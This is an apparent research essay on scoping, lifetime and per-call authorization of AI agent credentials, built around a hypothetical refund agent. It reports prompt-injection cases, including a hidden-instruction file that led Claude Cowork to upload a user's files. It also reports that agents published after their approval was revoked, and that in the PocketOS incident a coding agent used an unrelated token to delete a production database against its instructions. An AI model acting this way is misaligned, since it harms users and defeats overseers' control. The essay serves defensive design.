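A more practical objection is that narrow scopes are often unavailable. If the payment service's narrowest refund scope is refunds:create, the shop cannot get a token limited to 50 orders. Anbiaee and colleagues found that tokens in the Agent2Agent protocol are typically broad in scope.

The shop can get around this by putting a small service of its own between the agent and the payment service. This gateway would hold the broad token, and the agent would send it only an order number. The gateway would then:

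1. check that the order is in today's queue
2. look up the price and how much the shop has already refunded
3. send a refund for no more than the balance to the card that paid for the order

The agent would never hold the broad token, so hidden instructions could not make it use the token on other orders. AWS describes a similar arrangement for its own services, in which a Model Context Protocol server written by the customer attaches a session policy to every call it makes for an agent.

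The gateway takes work to build and maintain, and it becomes a valuable target because a flaw in it could expose all 10,000 orders. But it is an ordinary program with fixed rules, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a language model. The shop also has to make sure the agent has no other route to the payment service, such as a copy of the broad token in a configuration file.

Users of ready-made agents have fewer options. Someone who configures a coding assistant typically chooses a role for it but cannot change how it requests credentials, so there is no opportunity to add a session policy. AWS says that developers often give these assistants their own administrator roles, which are broad because people are supposed to exercise judgement when using them. AWS suggests two controls that do not depend on the assistant's code:

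- **Permission boundaries.** A security team can attach a boundary to a role to set the most it can ever permit. The effective permissions are again an intersection, this time of the role's own permissions and the boundary. This works best with roles created specifically for agents, because a boundary on a developer's own role restricts the developer too.
- **Rules that apply only to agents.** The Model Context Protocol servers that AWS operates add a marker to every request they pass on. A customer can write a rule that refuses deletions when the marker is present, while the developer can still delete files directly with the same role.

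The second control has a large gap because many coding assistants can run commands on the developer's computer. A deletion request sent to AWS this way carries no marker, so the rule does not apply. A permission boundary still applies, because AWS enforces it on the role however the request is sent. A company that needs to prevent deletions should therefore remove the permission from the role the assistant uses.

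The AgentCore findings suggest that coarse permissions persist partly for convenience. AWS's permission system could already restrict a role to a single agent's resources, but the starter toolkit created account-wide roles. Unit 42 concluded that the default configuration put ease of deployment ahead of least privilege. Broad roles rarely cause trouble during setup, whereas a missing permission produces an error that someone has to fix. AWS also warns that developers often add permissions as an agent gains new tools and do not remove permissions it no longer uses, so an agent that began with read-only access can end up with permission to write and delete across several services. AWS recommends reviewing agents' roles every quarter.

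Better tools would reduce the effort. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that in early December AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, along with dollar limits on spending on AI models. Separate identities should make it easier to give each agent its own role. The spending limits are a rare example of a cloud provider limiting an amount, but they cap only the cost of running the models, so they would not stop the refund agent from issuing improper refunds.

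Even with better tools, someone has to know what the task requires before the agent begins. This is easy for the refund queue, which is already a list of orders. A general assistant asked to "sort out the complaints from last week" has no such list. A later section covers experiments on whether software can match permissions to tasks like this. If the scope is too narrow, the agent gets stuck, and its owner may respond by granting far more than it needs.

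The same difficulty can arise in the refund queue. A customer might write that two parcels arrived broken when the ticket covers only one order. The agent would then have a good reason to request access to the second order, but it would make the same request if hidden text in the ticket had told it to. Whoever widens the scope has to decide which of these prompted the request after the agent has already read the ticket.

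## The case for authorizing each call separately

A narrow token can confine the refund agent to its queue, but somebody has to set the token's limits before the agent opens a ticket. Proponents of per-call authorization want a decision after the agent proposes a specific refund, when the order, amount and recipient are known. For the second broken parcel, a program or an employee could check the proposed refund against the delivery record before any money moves, and nobody would have to widen a token.

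### Three designs behind one name

Issuing a credential for each call can mean any of three designs. To see how they differ, suppose the agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions to refund $5,000 on order 8802, which is not in the queue.

| Design | What the credential permits | Response to the $5,000 request |
|---|---|---|
| Very short token | any refund, for five seconds | the payment service pays |
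| Single-use token | any refund, once | the payment service pays |
| Action-bound authorization | a $20 refund on order 1047, to the card that paid for it | the payment service refuses |

Very short lifetimes and single-use limits both make a stolen token less useful, because by the time a thief tries it, the token has probably expired or the agent has already used it. They do not stop a hijacked agent, which can ask the issuer for a new token before every refund. The issuer could limit the agent to 50 single-use tokens a day, which would cap the number of refunds but not their size or who receives them.

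With an action-bound authorization, the attacker has to get the issuer to approve the $5,000 refund itself. This makes the attack harder only if the issuer bases its decision on something other than the agent's claims, because signing whatever the agent proposes adds no protection.

### Tool access without a check on values

Common software for building agents does not authorize each call separately by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes between giving an agent a refund tool and authorizing a particular refund with particular values. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building agents, and of the agent toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none compares the values in a call with a policy before running it unless the developer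 adds that step. They may check the format of the values, but an attacker's correctly formatted account number would pass that check.

In Mellafe Zuvic's mock merchant system, a fixed piece of model output contained a request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code path made the change. A separate check called ScopeGate blocked the same request because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's list.

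Models do make such requests. In a companion test of 27 models, the planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%.

### From a proposed refund to a single payment

For the refund agent, per-call authorization would work like this:

1. The agent proposes an exact action in a fixed format: refund $20 on order 1047 to the card that paid for it.
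2. A program or a person outside the model decides whether the shop's policy allows the refund.
3. If it does, the authorizer signs an authorization that covers those values and no others.
4. The payment service, or a trusted program in front of it, checks that the request matches the authorization.
5. In the same operation, it makes the payment and marks the authorization as used.

ScopeGate is one way to carry out the policy decision without a language model. It checks that the policy lists the tool, then that restricted values, such as the destination account, are on an approved list. For payments, it requires an amount between zero and a ceiling. It also requires an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

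Small mistakes in such a program matter. An early version of ScopeGate accepted "NaN", the value computers use for "not a number", as an amount because NaN does not count as greater than the ceiling. After the fix, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to trick it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal and had 40 rounds to adapt.

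The policy, like the list of queued orders, has to come from outside the model. Otherwise, instructions hidden in a ticket could change both the policy and the request.

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, show how to tie an approval to one action. In their protocol, the agent proposes an operation *o*, and a separate program called the custodian, which holds the real credential, creates a random number *r* that works only once and expires within minutes. The user's device displays the operation. If the user approves, the device signs

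β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins pieces of data. The fixed label prevents a signature made for this purpose from being accepted for another. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it receives and checks the signature against it. If the agent has changed $20 to $5,000 since the approval, the fingerprint H(o) is different and the check fails. If the agent sends the same approval twice, the check fails because *r* has already been used. If the checks pass, the custodian makes the call itself and returns only the result.

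The signature protects whatever data the user's device signed, so the device must display all of it. If it showed the order number but not the amount, it would produce a valid signature on a refund that nobody had agreed to. The data format must also be unambiguous, or the device and the custodian could read the same data as different actions.

### Brokers that keep the credential from the model

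Like the gateway described earlier, SUDP's custodian is a credential broker, a program that holds a credential on an agent's behalf. Ordinary products already include simpler brokers. Anthropic recommends one in its guidance on deploying its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent sends requests without a credential, and a proxy outside the agent's environment adds the credential and forwards the request. The proxy can also restrict which addresses the agent reaches and keep a log. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, offers a similar arrangement in which the agent sees only a placeholder for the credential.

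A broker prevents the theft described earlier, in which the refund agent follows hidden instructions to send its token to an outside address. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested the broker that their employer, Corvic, sells. From inside the agent's environment, they searched environment variables, files and request headers for a GitHub credential, and called three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. None of their 16 checks exposed a credential, although a call to GitHub that needed one succeeded.

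Kenney and colleagues point out that an agent that holds no secret can still ask the broker for an operation that is authorized but destructive. They rated eight threats by likelihood and impact on a scale up to 25. They estimate that the broker lowers the rating for sending credentials to the wrong site from 20 to 4, but the rating for a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. Because they sell the product, the small improvement on permissions is more believable than the large one on misdirected credentials.

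As with the gateway, the agent must have no way around the broker. *Credentials should never reach the model*, a post by DataRobot, which sells agent software, warns that an agent with general internet access could bypass the broker by bringing its own token. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar case involving Claude Cowork, the company's desktop assistant. An outside party reported that a file with hidden instructions could also contain an attacker's API key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the user's folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its approved list. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token.

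A broker can prevent more misuse if it also decides whether to allow each call. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker of about 160 lines of Python that checks a short-lived, narrowed token on every tool call. It blocked four attacks that succeeded without it, including a confused-deputy attack and the use of a stolen token. A fully hijacked agent could still do anything its own token permitted. In the earlier example, a token for the 50 queued orders would therefore still let the refund agent issue the $900 in improper refunds, unless the broker also decided whether to allow each refund.

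### An approval that pays twice

Issuing a new single-use token for each call can also let an agent repeat an action that someone approved only once. Suppose an employee approves a $20 refund on order 1047, a $60 order in which one item arrived broken. The issuer creates a single-use token, and the payment service pays the $20 and rejects any further use of that token. But the service's reply is lost on the network, so the agent can't tell whether the payment went through and requests the refund again. Because the refund was approved, the issuer creates a second token, the payment service accepts it, and the customer receives $40 in total. Capping refunds at the order price would not prevent this, because $40 is less than $60.

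*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure semantic replay and measures how often agents request the same action again when the outcome is uncertain. Models from three families attempted 282 high-risk actions under four kinds of uncertainty, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents repeated the request in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

| What happened after the first request | Share of runs with a repeated request |
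|---|---|
| The acknowledgement was lost | 58.0% |
| The request timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The agent restarted or delegated the task | 24.0% |

An issuer that tracked only individual tokens created a new one for every repeated request. SUDP had the same weakness in this test. It rejected a second use of the same grant but allowed a new grant for the same approved action. An agent can trigger this without an attacker, since retrying after a timeout is sensible behaviour. An attacker could also trigger it by planting a false error message that prompts the agent to try again.

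The remedy, which Xu and colleagues call CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of a token. Each approval has a budget *b*, the number of times the action may happen. The system has to keep three counts within it:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issued slots ≤ b

A slot is permission for one execution, an admission is the start of an execution, and an effect is a payment that actually happens. For the $20 refund, *b* is 1.

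A ledger, stored so that it survives crashes, holds one record for each combination of an exact action and a particular confirmation by the user. In the refund example, it would work as follows:

1. The employee confirms the refund, and the ledger records one slot as "issued".
2. Before the software calls the payment service, it changes the slot to "prepared" and creates an idempotency key for it. Only one process can make this change, so two copies of the agent cannot both proceed.
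3. The payment service pays the $20, but its reply gets lost.
4. The agent asks again. The ledger finds the existing record and creates no new slot. The software repeats the call with the same key.
5. The payment service recognizes the key and returns the result of the first payment without paying again. The ledger changes the slot to "committed".

In the tests, CapLease stopped every duplicate and allowed every legitimate first action. An ordinary server-side ledger without CapLease's special token did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored record, not the credential's format. The protection held through 12,000 trials in which the researchers killed and restarted the software at different moments.

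The guarantee has three conditions. First, the payment service must honour the idempotency key. Otherwise, the ledger can limit how many payments start but cannot ensure that a retry has no further effect. Second, the software must recognize the same action when it is expressed differently, such as a refund of $20.00 and one of 2,000 cents. Separate rules for each tool reduced the share of disguised repeats it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. Third, a retry must refer to the original confirmation, because if the system prompts the employee again for the same refund and the employee agrees, the ledger counts a new approval.

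CapLease relies on an earlier check to determine whether the original approval was sound, and that check depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled tools that change data as read-only, 97% of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

### Approvals that do not cover the action

An approval can be withdrawn after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. Suppose the employee approves the $20 refund at 09:04. At 09:05 the customer's bank reverses the whole payment, and the employee withdraws the approval. If the agent last checked the approval at 09:04 and sends the request at 09:06, the shop refunds $20 of a payment it no longer has.

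*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, which are vendors' notices of flaws they have fixed, about approvals in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did. For instance, a Cursor user could approve a command whose arguments the screen did not show. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show which kinds of failure occur but not how common each is.

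Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which moves the decisive check to the moment the action takes effect. The service must find one complete justification for the exact action. The approval must still be valid, the facts behind it must be current, and any necessary earlier steps must be complete. The request must match what the approver agreed to, and the route by which it arrives must still be permitted.

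A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose the employee approved a refund when the order record was at version 7. The record then changed to version 8, and a manager approved a refund for that version but later withdrew that approval. A service that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8 would find both. But no live approval covers version 8, so commit-time authorization refuses the refund.

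The check and the action must also form one indivisible operation, or the approval could become invalid between them. This is difficult when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the payment. In that case, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action, and the payment service uses it up as it pays. If the employee withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, that one refund can still go through until the reservation expires.

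#### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro tested whether capable agents notice that an approval no longer holds and stop. The study gave five models 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the experimenter withdrew the approval or altered a fact behind it. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task anyway through an unauthorized action when the service made no extra check.

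| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, so they were willing to follow the rule, but most did not look for changes. GPT used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in only 12. The column without a signal is a somewhat unfair measure of the models, because in more than half of those runs no tool could have revealed the change.

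A second test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it, but in some runs the experimenter revoked the approval to publish after the agents had read it. When the release service checked only that the code and its target were unchanged, agents running GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 cases despite the revocation, and the code passed its tests every time. Commit-time authorization blocked all 12 of the publications with revoked approval and allowed all 12 with valid approval. After being blocked, the agents published to a separately approved test site in 11 cases, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. Agents running Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing.

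The 12-to-none result follows from the design, since a service that never checks approvals cannot refuse a revoked one. It is more informative that none of the three models checked the status before its first attempt to publish, and that they seldom stopped working after a refusal.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

Commit-time authorization does not protect against a dishonest or compromised approval service, or against an action that reaches its target by another route. It cannot take back information that the agent has already disclosed, and it does not check facts that the policy leaves out. If the shop's policy does not mention bank reversals, the refund in the example goes through as long as nobody withdraws the approval.

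*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) measures this last limit. Its system also ties a single-use approval to an exact action and checks it again when the action takes effect. On a test suite built by others, the system allowed all 700 legitimate actions and correctly handled every kind of change it was designed to track. It still permitted invalid actions in 25% of the attack suite, because those attacks broke rules its checks did not represent.

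### Delay and lost work

Software can check every call without slowing the agent down much. Santos-Grueiro's program took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer at the approval step than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The whole path of approval, reservation and final write took 47 to 57 milliseconds. At that rate, authorizing 50 refunds would take less than three seconds. CapLease's ledger took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and Yu and colleagues report less than a millisecond for each call through SUDP.

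Availability is a more serious problem. An agent with a 15-minute token can keep working through a short outage at the issuer, but one that needs a decision for every refund stops at once. For payments, stopping is probably right, since a late refund does less harm than a wrong one. The shop could use an ordinary token for looking up orders and require per-call authorization only for refunds. SUDP allows a similar division by letting a user issue standing grants for low-risk actions, such as reading an inbox.

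Strict checks also refuse some legitimate work. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once in Santos-Grueiro's tests, one succeeded and 15 failed because the first change made their approvals out of date. All five models also caused this problem on their own by sending two approved changes to one record together. Refunds on separate orders would seldom conflict like this. A clear reason for a refusal helps the agent recover. In 100 tasks under attack, Xu and colleagues found that agents safely completed nine after a bare refusal, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason to plan again.

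### Approval fatigue

The delay grows from milliseconds to many seconds when a person makes the decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much information the screen showed. At those speeds, an employee would need roughly 14 to 32 minutes to review 50 refunds.

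People also approve many requests that they should refuse:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% |

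This is a particular problem for action-bound authorization, which requires showing the exact values. Reviewers who saw those values still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. Further context helped, although the difference between the last two screens is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Yan (2026) found a similar rate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In one part of the study, 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of an agent's 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these in 96 of 238 cases (40.3%). Some approvals were harmless, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone did. But about a third let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

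Those participants faced only 18 prompts, and attention drops with heavier use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The 93% figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests may have deserved approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides better evidence from 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

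One reply from proponents is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84% by confining Claude Code to a restricted environment where most actions need no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which a user approves a whole plan instead of each step, and SUDP lets one signature cover a list of exact actions. The employee could then approve the day's refunds as a single list, with a fixed amount and recipient for each. This saves time, but an improper refund may be harder to spot among 50 entries than on its own screen.

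Another reply is to let users write standing rules, which Yan also tested. Participants who set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.

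The most promising reply is to let software make the routine decisions and have people handle the exceptions. Anthropic's version uses a model, which catches about 83% of actions in which Claude Code oversteps its task. For the refund agent, fixed rules could decide many of the requests. A program could approve a refund automatically if the delivery company has recorded the damage and the amount is no more than the price of the broken item. An employee would review only the rest, perhaps three or four a day. This approach depends on keeping attackers from writing to the records and on being able to distinguish a hijacked agent's request from a proper one.

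Even a careful decision about each call can miss harm that builds up over several. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. To catch this, the researchers built a monitor that records which data went into each file. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The refund agent would need a similar record for each customer. Otherwise, someone with ten orders could obtain ten refunds of $20, each small enough for automatic approval.

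## How much harm fits inside one validity window

A refund agent that misuses its token eventually stops for one of three reasons. It runs out of orders that the token covers, the token expires, or someone cuts off its access. If every improper refund does the same harm, a simple formula gives the total:

Harm = min(N, r × min(T, s))

Here *N* is the number of harmful actions the scope allows, *r* is how many the agent takes per second, *T* is the number of seconds left on the token, and *s* is the number of seconds until someone stops the agent. The agent can take *r* harmful actions per second for *T* or *s* seconds, whichever is shorter, up to a total of *N*.

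Suppose the hijacked agent issues 20 refunds a second and nobody notices. Each order cost $60, and the payment service refunds each one only once. At that rate, the agent refunds all 10,000 orders in 500 seconds.

| Time left on the token | Refunds if the scope is 10,000 orders | Loss | Refunds if the scope is 50 orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10,000 | $600,000 | 50 | $3,000 |
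| 5 minutes | 6,000 | $360,000 | 50 | $3,000 |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | $72,000 | 50 | $3,000 |
| 2.5 seconds | 50 | $3,000 | 50 | $3,000 |

To limit harm as much as the narrow scope does by shortening token lifetime alone, the shop would need tokens that last 2.5 seconds. Services often allow for clock differences much larger than that, and an agent running all day would need 34,560 tokens.

Automatic renewal would also remove the benefit of a short lifetime. If the agent gets a new token whenever the old one expires, *T* drops out of the formula and the harm is min(N, r × s). Two hundred 2.5-second tokens, used one after another, would cover all 10,000 orders in the same 500 seconds as a single long-lived token.

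Token lifetime can still affect *s*, because a signed token may keep working after the shop disables the agent. If the misuse starts at 09:04 and the shop disables the agent at 09:05, a token that lasts until 09:15 lets the agent refund every order by about 09:12. With one-minute tokens, the last one expires by 09:06, so the agent can issue at most 2,400 refunds.

The figures in the table are for the time left when the misuse begins. If planted text arrives at a random moment, half of the token's lifetime remains on average. A misaligned agent could start misusing the token as soon as it receives it.

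Assuming that every call does equal harm makes short lifetimes look more protective than they are, because an attacker can start with the most valuable targets. If 200 of the orders were for $2,000 laptops, the agent could refund those first and cost the shop $400,000 in ten seconds. In the extreme case, a single call does all the harm, so *N* is 1 and any token that is valid when the call arrives is enough.

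### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

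The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realizing it also permitted deletions. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says the database and all the backups on the same volume were gone in nine seconds.

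No outsider was steering the agent, and its instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That answer is weak evidence of why it acted because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far.

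Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

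The data was recoverable. Leib's ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) quotes both Crane and Cooper as saying that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of the two making direct contact. By then, two or three days had passed since the deletion. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

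Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. PocketOS could hardly have counted on recovering its data this way. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

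### Whether expiry or scope would have saved the database

The agent needed only one request to carry out the deletion, so a token one second from expiry would have worked as well as one with a year left.

An expiry date might have prevented the deletion by making the token useless before the agent found it. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gives one, but the token almost certainly had none. Abdelwahab and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) both call it "long-lived". In *Add expiration for tokens*, a request on Railway's forum from about four years ago, a user complained that tokens for Railway's command-line tool "don't expire at all". Railway marked the request as planned, but its current documentation, *Public API*, explains how to create each type of token without mentioning an expiry setting.

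If the token had expired after an hour, the agent would have had to find it within that hour. Crane does not say how old the token was, but it was kept in a file for occasional work on domains, so it was probably more than an hour old. In that case the agent's request would have failed, although the agent might then have looked for another credential.

PocketOS is therefore weak evidence that short token lifetimes are useless, even though nine seconds is far shorter than any practical lifetime. The agent used a token that nobody had issued to it. The case resembles later theft, which expiry is good at preventing, except that the company's own agent took the token. If Crane had given the agent the same token for the task that afternoon, a one-hour lifetime would have made no difference.

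A token that permitted only changes to domains would have prevented the deletion in either case. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious, so this token had access to the whole account. Both are partly right, because Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single environment, such as the test system, but lists none limited to one kind of operation. A token for the test environment could not have reached the production database. But if the domains were in production, as seems likely, Crane would have needed a production token, which might also have permitted the deletion.

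Railway responded by giving customers 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through the API, as they already had for deletions made through its website. This changed neither the token's lifetime nor its scope, so the token would still permit the request, but the deletion could be reversed. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample.

### How fast agents act

The rate of 20 refunds a second is an assumption, and measured rates range from far below to far above it. The rate depends most on whether the model chooses each action separately or starts a program that performs many.

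Agents that choose each action separately can be slow. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model running on a local computer attacked a mock database. In two runs, it found a leaked key and exported the protected records in six calls, taking 58 and 65 seconds, or about ten seconds per call. A third, failed run went at the same pace. Larger models on faster hardware may well be quicker, and several agents can work in parallel, so this pace is closer to a lower limit than to a typical rate.

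Short lifetimes look much better when the agent issues only one refund every ten seconds. A five-minute window then allows 30 refunds, fewer than the 50 that the narrow scope would permit. A 15-minute window allows 90 and a one-hour window allows 360, out of 10,000 orders. At this rate, the lifetime limits how much misuse is possible, provided the agent cannot renew its token.

An agent that can run code can exceed that pace by writing a loop once and letting the computer repeat it. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. Those files were on the developer's own computer, and deleting a local file is quicker than calling a payment service over the internet. But at the 47 to 57 milliseconds that Santos-Grueiro measured for a fully authorized write, a program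 could still complete 18 to 21 writes a second, one after another. The assumed rate of 20 a second is therefore realistic for a program that sends refunds one at a time, and a program that sent several at once could exceed it.

The shop can prevent this by giving the agent a refund tool that handles one order per call and no means of running its own code. The service can also limit how many requests it accepts. Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 50 requests a second but only 10,000 an hour. An agent at full speed would use up the hourly quota in 200 seconds, so within that hour a five-minute token would permit as many requests as a one-hour token. If the payment service allowed the refund agent 60 refunds an hour, the agent could still finish its queue of 50. A hijacking could then cost the shop at most $3,600 in the first hour, even if the token covered every order, but this kind of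 limit can't prevent a single disastrous call.

### How fast anyone stops them

Software can cut off an agent almost at once if something sets off an alarm. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an attacker with a valid token logged in to a decoy server that no legitimate program had reason to visit. The login triggered a revocation, and the service refused the attacker's next request no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

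The time before the alarm can be much longer. Ghifiardi also planted a canary, a fake credential that raises an alarm when anyone tries it. Three attacking agents used the canary 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it and immediately lost access. An agent that never tries the canary sets off no alarm, and the refund agent would have no reason to try another credential because its own token already covers the orders. The canary can also cut off a legitimate agent. In one run, an agent that already had the correct key tried the canary instead and lost its access.

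People are slower, as an attack on Railway in October shows. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, give the times (in UTC):

- **07:28, 20 October.** The attacker exploited a flaw in Railway's build system and obtained a credential belonging to its build servers.
- **13:58.** Unusual requests set off an alert that called in the engineer on duty.
- **17:28.** Railway revoked and replaced the credential.
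- **09:24, 21 October.** Railway finally removed the attacker, who had meanwhile found other ways in.
- **20:19.** Railway invalidated every user's sessions and tokens.

The first credential stayed valid for ten hours after the theft, and more than six of those hours passed before the alert reached anyone. Railway describes the attack as a contest of "agent speed", in which the attacker used AI models to search for weaknesses while engineers closed them. Although the credential was stolen rather than misused by Railway's own agent, delays in noticing and responding matter in both cases.

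The table applies these response times to the refund agent, assuming its token covers all 10,000 orders and renews automatically. The second row uses the time volunteers in the earlier approval study took to judge one request.

| What stops the agent | Time | Refunds at one every 10 seconds | Refunds at 20 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic revocation once an alarm sounds | 0.3 seconds | 0 | 6 |
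| A person who is already watching | 16–39 seconds | 1–3 | 320–780 |
| A planted credential that the agent tries | 39–59 seconds | 3–5 | 780–1,180 |
| A response as quick as Crane's alert to Railway | 10 minutes | 60 | 10,000 |
| A response as slow as Railway's in October | 10 hours | 3,600 | 10,000 |

The second row is generous, because the volunteers knew they had a decision to make. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, says that Crane was monitoring the agent as it deleted the database and could not stop it. Crane's own account does not mention this, but nine seconds would have been too short even for most of the volunteers, who had the request in front of them.

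Common token lifetimes are longer than an agent needs to act but shorter than people may take to respond. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that an agent's tool call may begin and end within a conventional session. Access tokens commonly last an hour, and a few last only five minutes. *HDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording who delegated a task to an agent, gives its tokens 24 hours by default and advises lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. A fast program with a one-hour token could refund all 10,000 orders in under 15 minutes. A slow agent could issue 360 refunds in the hour. If the token then expired and could not be renewed, that would be a tenth of the refunds the agent could issue in the ten hours that Railway took.

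That benefit disappears if the agent can renew its token, and it can often do so for months. The access tokens in Railway's *Login & Tokens* last an hour, but each refresh token lasts a year, and each replacement restarts that year. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has required expiring tokens for new public apps since April 2026. Its *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* cites the risk of leaks as the reason, and its *More resilient refreshes for expiring offline access tokens* lists a normal refresh-token lifetime of 90 days. If an agent renews on schedule, only *N*, *r* and *s* limit the harm.

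### Experiments on lifetime and scope

No published experiment appears to have tested the formula directly by varying token lifetime and scope in every combination and counting the agents' harmful actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers usually treat credentials as a configuration matter, and that almost none of the work it classified dealt with revoking a token once the authority behind it had lapsed.

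The evidence on scope alone is better. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) ran five small models through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Hagverdiyev recorded each request a model made and sent the identical request to the service under a broad token and under tokens limited to the task, so the comparison could not be affected by a model behaving differently the second time.

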